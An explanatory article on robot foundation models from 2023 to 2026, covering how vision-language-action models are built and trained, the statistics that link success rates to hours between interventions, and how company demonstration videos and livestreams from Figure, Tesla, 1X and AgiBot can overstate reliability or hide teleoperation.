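# Robot foundation models, 2023 to 2026: demonstrations compared with reliable deployment

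## What robot foundation models are and how their results are reported

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on broad data, that controls robots on many tasks, often after further training. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a text instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and outputs robot movements. A VLA is one kind of policy, which is the roboticists' term for any trained program that uses sensor data to choose a robot's next movement. General-purpose language models can also direct robots, though they were built mainly for text and images.

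Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where engineers can decide in advance which objects will appear and where. The start-up Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), observed that methods that generalize only weakly can do very well in such places. Homes, shops and hospitals are harder because each one is different and people don't rearrange them to suit the robot. Robot foundation models are meant to handle that variety.

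Between 2023 and 2026, developers demonstrated robots that used foundation models to fold laundry, clear kitchens and work in factories. A robot that does a job on camera may still need a person to rescue it several times a day. The more demanding standard is dependable physical agency, the ability of an AI system to do varied physical work in places not prepared for it, without people rescuing it. Judging how close the robots are to this standard requires some knowledge of how the models work, because the difficulty of a test depends on how much it differs from the training.

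### From camera image to movement

Most VLAs start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images and has already been trained on large amounts of web text and pictures. Developers add a part that outputs movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe Physical Intelligence's 2026 model in *π0.7*. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints and an instruction. An encoder converts the images into tokens, the numerical units that language models use for text, and a VLM with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) processes all the inputs together. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", takes the VLM's internal activity as input and outputs an action chunk, a list of the next 50 commands for the joints or grippers.

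Most of the company's robots accept 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk, so the model replans two or three times a second. If a towel slips, the model plans the next chunk from the towel's new position.

A network designed for words has to be adapted to produce movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) has the model write movements as if they were text, dividing each direction of motion into 256 steps and giving each step its own token. This keeps training simple but limits precision. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) instead uses flow matching, in which the network starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a plausible chunk of movement. If a robot could grasp a mug from the left or the right, a network that learned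 the average of the two grasps might close the gripper on neither side. Flow matching can represent both grasps and produce one of them.

A VLM with billions of parameters also runs too slowly to make the many corrections a second that a hand needs as it closes on a glass. Figure, a company in San Jose, California, split the work between two networks running at different speeds. It describes the arrangement in detail in *Helix*, the announcement of its first VLA for humanoid robots.

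The slow network is a 7-billion-parameter VLM that runs seven to nine times a second. It takes a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command such as "Pick up the desert item". From these it computes a list of numbers, called a latent vector, that encodes what the robot should be doing (here, reaching for a toy cactus). The fast network has only 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second, so it issues about 22 to 29 sets of commands for every update from the slow network. It combines the newest images and joint readings with the latest latent vector, and outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. If the cactus rolls, the fast network can adjust the hand without waiting for the VLM to process the scene again.

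Each network runs on its own onboard processor. The latent vector is always slightly out of date by the time the fast network uses it, so Figure built the same delay into training. The fast network also estimates how much of the task is complete, which lets the robot stop and move on to the next command.

### How the models learn

The basic method is imitation learning. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) through a task while a computer records what the cameras saw and how the robot moved. Each recording is a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded movements from the recorded images. Ai and colleagues write the aim as

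$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where *o* stands for the recent camera images and joint positions, *C* for the instruction, *a* for the next *H* movements in the recording, *D* for the whole collection of recordings and *θ* for the network's parameters. In words: make the movements in the recordings as probable as possible, given what the robot could see and what the instruction was. Nothing in the formula rewards finishing the job. A policy trained only on clean demonstrations learns what competent movement looks like, and may have seen few examples of how to recover once something has gone wrong.

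Demonstrations are slow to collect. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, and saved some labor by using a VLM afterwards to write the instruction that would have led to each clip. Language models could be trained on the enormous quantity of text that people had already written for their own purposes, which is in the same form the models have to produce. Robots need recordings that pair sensor readings with the motor commands that followed, and hardly anyone makes those in daily life. Ordinary video shows hands moving but doesn't record joint angles or grip forces. Recordings from one robot also transfer imperfectly to another. Ai and colleagues found that a longer, heavier pair of arms needed a different strategy for the same task.

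Figure argued in *Introducing Index* that the data for a general-purpose robot "doesn't exist on the internet", and its app pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or stocking shelves. At the time of the announcement, the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, a rate that would match the length of Helix's 500 hours of teleoperation in under 17 minutes. An hour of this video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, because the video contains no robot commands and Figure discards part of it as poor, fraudulent or repetitive. But people's homes provide more variety than a teleoperation laboratory can. Figure counted 116 different environments and 1,146 different objects per 1,000 hours. In an earlier experiment, *Project Go-Big*, Figure trained Helix to output walking directions and speeds using video of people and no robot recordings of that skill.

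Robot models can also learn in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's 2026 version of Helix, which added walking and a third, still faster network that handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. The score depended on how closely a simulated body followed more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Figure ran over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and randomly varied their physical properties, so that real-world conditions would fall within the range the network had trained on. Training this way on a real robot would involve too many falls to be practical. Simulation works well for balance because a simulator can model a body's own mechanics fairly well, but crumpled cloth and cluttered drawers are harder to simulate.

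Reinforcement learning can also use a real robot's own attempts. Physical Intelligence had earlier trained specialist policies this way for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. It then trained one general model, π0.7, on recordings of those specialists, failed attempts, and moments when people stepped in to correct a robot. Because plain imitation would have copied the failures too, the developers labeled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag for mistakes, and included these labels in the model's instructions. When the model controls a robot, the instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes.

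A model is usually pretrained on a broad mixture like this first. It may then be fine-tuned, which means trained further on data from a particular task, robot or place. Much of the disagreement about what a model can do concerns how much fine-tuning it received before the test, and where.

### The main models, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: RT-2, from Google DeepMind. It adapted existing VLMs to output robot movements and established the VLA as a type of model.
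- June 2024: OpenVLA, from a team led by researchers at Stanford University. Its developers released it openly, so that other laboratories could fine-tune and test it. They trained it on a shared collection of more than a million robot recordings from 21 institutions.
- October 2024: π0, from Physical Intelligence. It joined a VLM to a flow-matching action expert, which made fast, continuous movement possible.
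- February 2025: Helix, from Figure. It controlled a humanoid's whole upper body, down to individual fingers, with the two-speed design described above.
- March 2025: Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind. The company built it on Gemini 2.0, its general-purpose model, and designed it to adapt to unfamiliar robot bodies.
- April 2025: π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. The company trained it on a deliberate mixture of web data, spoken coaching and recordings from several kinds of robot, with the aim of working in homes absent from training. The model first writes itself a short step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then computes the movement.
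- 2026: π0.7, from Physical Intelligence. Besides the quality labels, it accepts computer-generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.
- September 2026: Helix 2.5, from Figure. The company pretrained it on the video collected through its app.

Helix 2.5 departs from the approach that RT-2 introduced. According to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure started it from random parameters and pretrained it on human behavior alone, whereas Helix 02 had started from a VLM. RT-2's developers used knowledge from the web because physical data was scarce. Figure is betting that it can now collect enough physical data to do without that knowledge.

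### Four questions to ask of any result

Developers mostly report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed its task. A trial, also called a rollout, is one attempt from a set starting position. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success, what the model had seen in training, who could intervene and how long the robot ran.

Measures of success vary even within one company, Physical Intelligence. For π0.5, it averaged scores over subtasks, counting, for example, the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place. A robot that puts away nine dishes out of ten every time scores 90% on that measure, but 0% on one that requires an empty counter. Partial success may still be useful to a householder, but the two scores are not comparable. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues report success rates for some tasks and "task progress", a score with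 partial credit, for others. They also report throughput, meaning successes per hour, because a robot can succeed almost every time and still be too slow to be useful. Their throughput figures are relative to an earlier specialist policy, so a score of 1.0 means as many successes per hour as the specialist, but does not show how many that is.

A model's training data matters most when a developer calls a test zero-shot, meaning that the place, the object or the task was absent from training. Figure tested Helix only on objects it had not handled in training, so those tests were zero-shot for objects. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in new homes. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in new homes and with new objects, but had already fine-tuned it on each chore elsewhere. Fox (2026) notes in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that earlier versions of Helix had trained on data from the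 places where they would operate. Physical Intelligence acknowledged in 2025 that impressive VLA demonstrations typically took place in or near the training setting. Larger datasets make novelty harder to establish, and Ai and colleagues concede that they generally cannot quantify how new a test instruction is because their data is so broad.

An intervention is any moment when a person must correct, reset, rescue or take over from the robot. Teleoperation is the extreme case, and viewers may be unable to distinguish it from autonomy. Spoken help is easier to overlook. A person can talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The person supplies the plan, and the robot computes all its own movements. The developers can then train the model on this coaching so that it generates the steps itself. Developers also differ in how they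 score interventions. PyTorchKR reports that Figure stopped a Helix 2.5 trial and recorded a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety, but a more lenient scorer could let the robot continue. Even a trial with no interventions usually has someone standing by. Unsupervised operation is a much stronger condition, because it includes only working time in which no person watches the robot or stands ready to step in.

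Most published trials last minutes. When Figure introduced Helix 02, it showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes and said it believed this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed on its own. An eight-hour shift equals 120 consecutive runs of that length, so a fault too rare to appear in twenty trials is more likely to appear during a shift.

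## How a success rate translates into hours without human help

A success rate describes single attempts at a task. A household or factory also needs to know how long the robot can work before it needs help from a person. That depends on how many steps the task has, how fast the robot works and which mistakes it can correct by itself. A few formulas connect these quantities.

### Tasks with many steps

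Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. The chance of completing the whole task is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

$$P_{\text{task}} = p^{n}$$

Helix 2.5 tidied away a roomful of toys in about 40% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Each trial involved 13 to 15 toys, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, and a single toy left out counted as failure. Taking 14 toys and solving for *p* gives

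$$p = 0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$$

So a robot that usually fails to clear the room may still handle about 94% of the toys correctly, missing one in 16. To clear the room nine times in ten, it could miss only one toy in 133. To clear it 99 times in 100, it could miss only about one in 1,400. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives a smaller example of how errors compound. One system's success rate was about a third lower on two-handed sequences than on one-handed ones, because a mistake by either hand counted as a failure.

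The 94% figure is only a rough estimate because real steps are not independent. If the robot handled 98% of toys correctly in half of the homes and 80% in the other half, it would clear about 75% of the rooms in the easier homes and 4% in the harder ones. That is again 40% overall, but the average success rate per toy would be 89%. Differences between toys raise the average instead. If the robot always succeeded with 13 toys and failed with the fourteenth 60% of the time, the average would be about 96%.

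*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that difficulty clusters like this. It tested three robot models on the same 1,000 cluttered scenes in simulation. If the models' successes had been independent, all three would have succeeded in about 5.5 scenes. All three succeeded in 38, so some scenes were evidently easier for every model.

### Retries and error detection

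A robot can become more reliable without getting any better at a single attempt, if it notices a failure and tries again. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), describes such a moment in Figure's footage of Helix 2.5. The robot missed its grasp on the last item in the room, then tried from another angle without stopping for help. With up to *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

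$$P_{\text{step}} = 1-(1-p)^{k}$$

A robot that handles 94% of toys on the first attempt would handle 99.6% with one retry. Its chance of clearing all 14 would rise from just over 40% to about 95%. (Helix 2.5 already retries, so its own 94% presumably includes some of this gain.)

The calculation assumes that the robot always notices its mistake, that the toy is still within reach, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Without those assumptions, the formula for a single retry becomes

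$$P_{\text{step}} = p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,p_2$$

where *d* is the chance that the robot notices the failure, *r* the chance that the failure left something to retry, and *p*₂ the chance that the second attempt works. If the robot notices only half of its failures, its chance of clearing the room drops from 95% to 64%. The drop is nearly as large if it notices every failure but a toy that slipped once slips again half the time.

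Noticing failures is itself difficult. Guru and colleagues showed several vision-language models videos of simulated robot attempts and asked them to label each one a success or one of four kinds of failure. No model was right more than about 63% of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labeled over half of one robot model's successes as failed grasps. A robot acting on that judgment would waste time redoing finished work and might undo it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) instead develops monitors that check for inconsistencies in the policy's behavior and departures from normal progress. They need no recordings of past failures and are designed to detect failures before they happen.

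Early warning matters most where *r* is zero. Retrying cannot repair a broken glass, and food has already burnt by the time a robot notices smoke. Suppose the robot is clearing glasses instead of toys, and one failed grasp in ten breaks the glass. If 94% of attempts succeed, the robot would break at least one glass in about one of every twelve 14-glass loads, even if it detected every failure and could retry without limit. The only remedies are a better first attempt or a monitor that stops the robot before the glass breaks.

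### From failures per task to hours between failures

If a robot makes *a* attempts an hour and a fraction *f* of them fail, the mean time between failures, in hours, is

$$T_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{a f}$$

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. At that pace:

| Failure rate per part | Mean time between failures | Chance of a ten-hour shift with no failure |
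|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 minutes | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 14 hours | 49% |
| 0.01% | 139 hours | 93% |

The last column applies the compounding formula to the 720 parts in a ten-hour shift. A robot that averages 14 hours between failures completes a shift without a failure only about half the time, because failures are not evenly spaced.

Figure's targets at BMW show how much stricter a per-shift standard can be than a success rate. One target was to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. The other was to complete a shift without a person pausing or resetting the robot. A shift at 72 parts an hour contains 240 cycles, so a robot that barely met the first target would fail two or three. It could meet the second target only by correcting those mistakes itself.

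For this reason a buyer would want separate rates for failures the robot recovers from itself, failures that need a person and failures that do damage. Suppose 1% of parts slip, and the robot recovers from 90% of these slips itself, calls a person for 9% and damages something in 1%. At 72 parts an hour, a part would slip every 83 minutes, and the robot would need help every 15 hours and do damage every 139 hours, or about once in 14 shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on the damage rate and on what the robot is handling.

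*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, measures the second kind directly. It defines the mean time between interventions as the length of a run divided by the number of interventions. In its real-world test, a humanoid packed objects from two bins into boxes on a moving conveyor for an hour. Missing the time limit or needing an emergency stop by the operator counted against the robot, but picking up the wrong number of objects did not if the robot corrected the mistake in time. Tommoro's model succeeded in 82.7% of attempts and averaged 137 seconds between interventions, so a person had to step in about 26 times in the hour. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which Tommoro had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, succeeded in 19.6% and averaged 46 seconds.

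A robot that works faster can need help more often even if its success rate does not fall, because it makes more attempts, and so fails more times, per minute. In simulation, Tommoro trained its model on demonstrations whose slow stretches had been shortened. Output rose from about 250 to 573 tasks an hour and the success rate rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39.

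A count of interventions also leaves out how long each one lasts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is under way, averaged over *N* runs of *T* steps:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_N}{N\,T}$$

Here *U*₁ is the number of time steps in the first run during which the robot has stopped or is asking for help, *U*₂ the number in the second, and so on. Twenty-six interventions of ten seconds each take up about four minutes of an hour, while 26 of a minute each take up nearly half of it. The share of time taken up largely determines how many robots one remote operator can look after. The paper recommends tracking this rate alongside the success rate, since a robot can finish more tasks by asking for help more often. Help can also reduce the need for later help. *ARMADA* (2025)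 describes a system that detects failures and hands control to a person. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning.

### How many trials a claim needs

The formulas so far treat the success rate as known, but developers have to estimate it, usually from very few trials. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a reported success rate was based on. Among the real-robot experiments that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was ten trials.

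Take a robot that succeeds in 19 trials out of 20. Its observed rate is 95%, but a robot whose true rate was 80% would do at least as well about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. One standard version is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to sets of ten trials. The two ends of the interval are

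$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left[\,n\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}\,\right]$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* about 1.96. For 19 out of 20 it runs from 76% to 99%. A more cautious exact calculation gives 75% to 99.9%. At 72 attempts an hour, the ends of that second range correspond to a failure every three minutes and a failure every eleven hours, so the test leaves open nearly everything an employer would want to know.

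Comparing two policies takes even more trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The first policy's success rate is almost 19 percentage points higher, but there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

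High reliability has a simpler rule. If a robot fails with probability *f* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

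Twenty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 trials.

A factory robot loading 72 parts an hour could load 3,000 in 42 hours, less than one week of ten-hour shifts. Home chores take much longer to test. 智东西 reports that Helix 2.5 needed more than five minutes to fold four towels, so 3,000 repetitions would take over 250 hours, not counting time spent unfolding the towels. Automated testing can help with short tasks. Abuelsamen cites AutoEval, which ran about 850 trials on a robot arm in 24 hours with three interventions.

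### Why results from one room do not carry over

Three thousand trials without a failure in one kitchen would show how reliable the robot is in that kitchen, but not elsewhere. The usual confidence intervals require test environments drawn independently from the whole range in which the robot will work, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains. Repeated trials in one room share its lighting, furniture and counter height, so if one of these suits the robot, it helps in every trial.

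Statisticians adjust for such clustering by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*m* is the number of trials in each room, and *ρ* runs from 0, where trials in the same room are no more alike than trials in different rooms, to 1, where every trial in a room has the same outcome. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred trials in one room are worth about two trials in separate rooms, while a hundred trials spread over 20 rooms, five in each, are worth about 33. Abuelsamen applies the same reasoning to objects, and estimates that a claim about unfamiliar objects accurate to within ten percentage points would require 93 different objects, however many times the robot tried each. The 3/*n* rule also applies to homes, so a robot that worked perfectly in 30 randomly chosen homes might still be unable to do the job in up to about 10% of homes.

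Conditions also vary within a room. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real-world trials of three tasks, moving the object around a grid of 121 positions and changing the table height and camera view. They argue that a single success rate hides how performance differs across such setups, and that a small random sample of setups can happen to include mostly easy or mostly hard ones.

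Trials in a long run also depend on one another because each starts from whatever the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory work, therefore recommends counting each whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence between jobs. Tommoro found that models could score well on single trials and then deteriorate quickly when the task repeated. Ordinary test trials, in which a person restores the scene before every attempt, would miss much of this deterioration. Tommoro retrained π0.5 on unstructured practice and on continuous recordings in which the end of one cycle led into the next, and the model's success rate on the conveyor rose from 19.6% to 67.5%.

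## What company demonstration videos show and leave out

A demonstration video records a trial that the company chose to publish. If the footage is genuine and nobody was controlling the robot remotely, it shows that one robot carried out one behavior once in one place. That can be important when no robot has done the task before. But a single video can't establish a success rate, because viewers don't know how many other trials the company ran or how they ended.

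### Choosing the take

Suppose a robot completes a task in 30% of attempts, and its maker films ten independent attempts. By the same formula as for retries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is nearly 100%, so a clip of one success barely helps a viewer tell the two robots apart. The better robot is only 1.03 times as likely to produce such a clip, compared with three times as likely if the maker had promised to publish a single attempt whatever happened.

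Choosing the best takes has a larger effect when a video cuts between scenes. A robot that succeeds at each scene 30% of the time would get through five in a row about once in 400 tries. If the crew films each scene ten times and uses the best takes, it has an 87% chance of getting a video with no failures.

Long uncut takes are much harder to select. If failures arrive at random, on average once every *T* minutes, the chance of a clean take lasting *t* minutes is *e* to the power −*t*/*T*:

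| Average time between failures | One clean four-minute take | At least one clean four-minute take in ten | One clean hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 14% | 77% | almost zero |
| 15 minutes | 77% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 97% | over 99.9% | 61% |

A robot that fails once every 15 minutes on average can easily complete a four-minute video without failing, but its maker would need about 38 attempts for an even chance of recording a full hour without a failure.

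Makers also choose which tasks to film, but in November 2026 a rival effectively chose one for Figure. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, said on November 18 that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He suggested that a robot asked to fetch an apple from a table would fail if someone moved the table. Five days later Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 robot fetching an apple, putting it back, and finding it again after a person had moved the table. Adcock called this zero-shot and fully autonomous. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026), pointed out that such a short clip cannot show how the robot would perform in unfamiliar places, and that outsiders cannot check the claim of autonomy. The clip counts against Musk's specific prediction, but Figure had time to film hundreds of takes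 in those five days, and "zero-shot" could refer to the room, the apple or the task.

### Speed, resets, rooms and objects

Companies often speed up their footage because the robots are slow. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined a video in which a robot from the company SkildAI puts earphones into their charging case. They estimated that the robot was at least three times slower than a person, but the playback speed varied too much for them to be sure.

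A cut can also remove a reset, in which someone puts a dropped object back or restarts the robot. Resets matter most when a robot is working near its limits. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, an early 2025 write-up on moving packages between conveyor belts, counted reset time against the robot's output. Speeding the robot up by as much as 50% raised output. At higher speeds, its movements became so imprecise that it needed frequent resets, and output fell. An edited video of the robot at its fastest setting could have shown only the quick movements.

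Viewers can rarely tell whether the robot trained in the room or on the objects shown. In Physical Intelligence's video of a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those locks. They also describe a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that helps assemble a simple IKEA shelf. It handles only one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to grip.

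Figure's household videos leave most of these questions open. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* (2025) shows a robot separating stacked plates and passing a glass from one hand to the other. Figure said its four-minute kitchen run of January 2026 had no resets and no human intervention. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from a little over a month later, shows a robot wiping a table, collecting toys in a bin and switching off a television with its remote control. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* (2026), two robots make a bed and tidy the room in under two minutes, coordinating only by watching each other through their cameras. In its write-ups of the dishwasher, living-room and bedroom videos, Figure gives no success rate or number of takes and does not say whether the model had trained in the room.

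*What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a reporter's visit to Figure's headquarters in the summer of 2025, where a robot loaded a washing machine. Twice in a row, the robot dropped a piece of clothing and could not pick it up, and an engineer removed the clothing with a litter-picker. Perrigo concluded that the robots were less reliable than Figure's videos and blog posts suggested. The dishwasher write-up, published at about the same time, claims that Helix can "recover gracefully from errors like misgrasps or collisions". Both accounts could be accurate, since adjusting a bad grip is easier than retrieving a shirt from the floor, but a household robot would need to do both.

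### Remote operation and what makers disclosed

A video of a teleoperated robot shows that the arms, hands and motors are good enough for the task when a person makes the decisions. It shows almost nothing about the policy, so viewers who don't know that a person is in control can be badly misled.

In January 2024 researchers at Stanford University released videos of Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, cooking a meal of several courses. The researchers said that a person was steering the robot as it cooked, and they separately showed shorter tasks it had learned to do alone. One of them also posted a reel of mistakes the robot made when working autonomously. Many people who saw the cooking clips on social media still thought the robot was cooking autonomously.

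The same month, Musk posted a clip of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. He added that it would eventually do so anywhere, without needing the fixed table and single-shirt box that Tesla had used to simplify the scene.

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. When a guest asked, an operator speaking through one robot acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Press reports over the next few days showed that Tesla staff had been controlling much of what the robots did. The robots could walk by themselves, but they depended on people to converse and handle drinks, which guests were likely to find most impressive.

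The company 1X disclosed more when it launched its home robot NEO in October 2025, but the disclosure was easy to miss. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) describes the episode. The launch film labelled the scenes in which AI controlled the robot. The reviewer Marques Brownlee identified two of them, answering the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the film presented as AI was "100% autonomous". But when the *Wall Street Journal* tested NEO, an operator in another room was steering it with a virtual-reality headset. The film's labels may have been accurate, but viewers had to notice which scenes lacked one. The text of 1X's post on X, which drew 69 million impressions, included no label.

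### Long uncut runs and livestreams

In June 2025 Figure published an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The robot moved cardboard boxes quickly and handled soft packages more gently, flattening them so that a scanner could read the barcodes. Figure claimed about 95% accuracy. Because the footage is continuous, outsiders can see the errors and time the work. Rivière and Denain judged that the robot had occasional difficulties but no prolonged failures, and that it was roughly four times slower than an average worker. They noted that the video did not test new types or sizes of package.

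Figure went much further in May 2026 with a livestream planned to last eight hours. Three Figure 03 robots took turns at one sorting station, where they had to find each package's barcode and place the package barcode-down on the belt. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported only a couple of errors in the part its reporter watched. Adcock said the robots took about three seconds per package, which he called equal to a person's pace.

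Figure AI kept its humanoids sorting for 200 hours and reported about 250,000 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run*. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern beat a robot by only a few hundred packages. The gap in speed between robots and people had narrowed since 2025, although an intern may be slower than an experienced sorter.

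TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Adcock describing the first 24 hours as "continuous autonomous operation without failure". Yet the roboticist Ayanna Howard, whose comments appear in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor. Adcock evidently meant that the work never stopped. At a 1% error rate, the robots would have mishandled 2,500 packages in 200 hours without stopping. The technology site Noqta reports that the policy could also reset itself when a robot got stuck, which would avoid an intervention but still take time. The robots also rotated, so each worked for about 67 hours on average. Howard also objected that they did only one small part of the sorting job.

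A livestream rules out discarded takes and sped-up footage, and it makes resets hard to hide. It doesn't rule out teleoperation, since remote operators can work in shifts. Some viewers suspected teleoperation when a robot touched its head as if its operator were adjusting a headset. TechRadar's reporter was unconvinced, and the gesture is weak evidence. Because Helix runs on the robot's own processors, an independent observer could test for teleoperation by cutting the robot's wireless connection.

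The Chinese company AgiBot has livestreamed its robots working in businesses. In July 2026 its humanoids worked for six days in a tablet factory in Nanchang. CNN Indonesia's *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026) reports a total of 17,000 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. If each tablet counted as one attempt, that means about two failures, which is enough data to put the true failure rate below about 0.04% for that job in that factory. Like Figure's claim of "without failure", the success rate depends heavily on whether mistakes that the robot or a person quickly corrected counted as failures.

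AgiBot's November livestream was a harder test. Six robots spent 24 hours in an operating convenience store in Shanghai, making coffee, stocking shelves, fetching goods and cleaning. People put obstacles in their way and shook a container while a robot was trying to take food from it. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports 1,730 completed tasks, or about 12 per robot per hour, but 683 of them were greetings to customers. Two robots failed AgiBot's assessment. One was too slow to keep the shelves stocked, and the cleaning robot left its route and ran out of the store after encountering a full trash can. AgiBot did not specify how much human help or maintenance the robots needed. The stream is useful mainly because it showed failures that a company would normally cut. It also suggests how much performance can drop when the tasks are more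 varied than conveyor-belt work.

### How makers label autonomy

In October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers for a statement of whether the robot was acting by itself. Figure stated in all three of its videos that the robot was. AgiBot partly labeled its one video. Boston Dynamics gave no statement in its three videos, and neither did Unitree or UBTECH in their one video each. Token Runner could not check 1X's one video because it had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering.

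The sample is small, and a missing label is not evidence of teleoperation. Practice also varies within companies. Unitree marked a September post "Fully Autonomous" but put no label on the launch of its H2-X robot a few weeks later, which drew 14.7 million impressions. Figure's write-ups vary more than the count suggests. The living-room page refers to "long horizon autonomy", while the dishwasher and bedroom pages never use the word and instead attribute the behavior to Helix, which implies autonomy without stating that nobody intervened. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations, so even a clear label depends on the company's own account.

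### The case for publishing demonstrations

Makers can reasonably reply that a robot has to do a task once before anyone can measure how often it succeeds. Figure's package sorting supports this argument, since anyone who dismissed its first clips as staged would have underestimated the progress that followed. The early-2025 version learned from only eight hours of selected demonstrations. Within about 15 months, the company had gone from short clips to 200 hours of public operation, and its robots nearly matched a human sorter.

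Physical Intelligence made its key-turning video in response to a set of challenge tasks that a roboticist had designed to be beyond the robots of the time. He explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using cameras alone, and he concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. However, Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate across the company's challenge tasks at around 52%. Most of the tasks used less than nine hours of task-specific training data.

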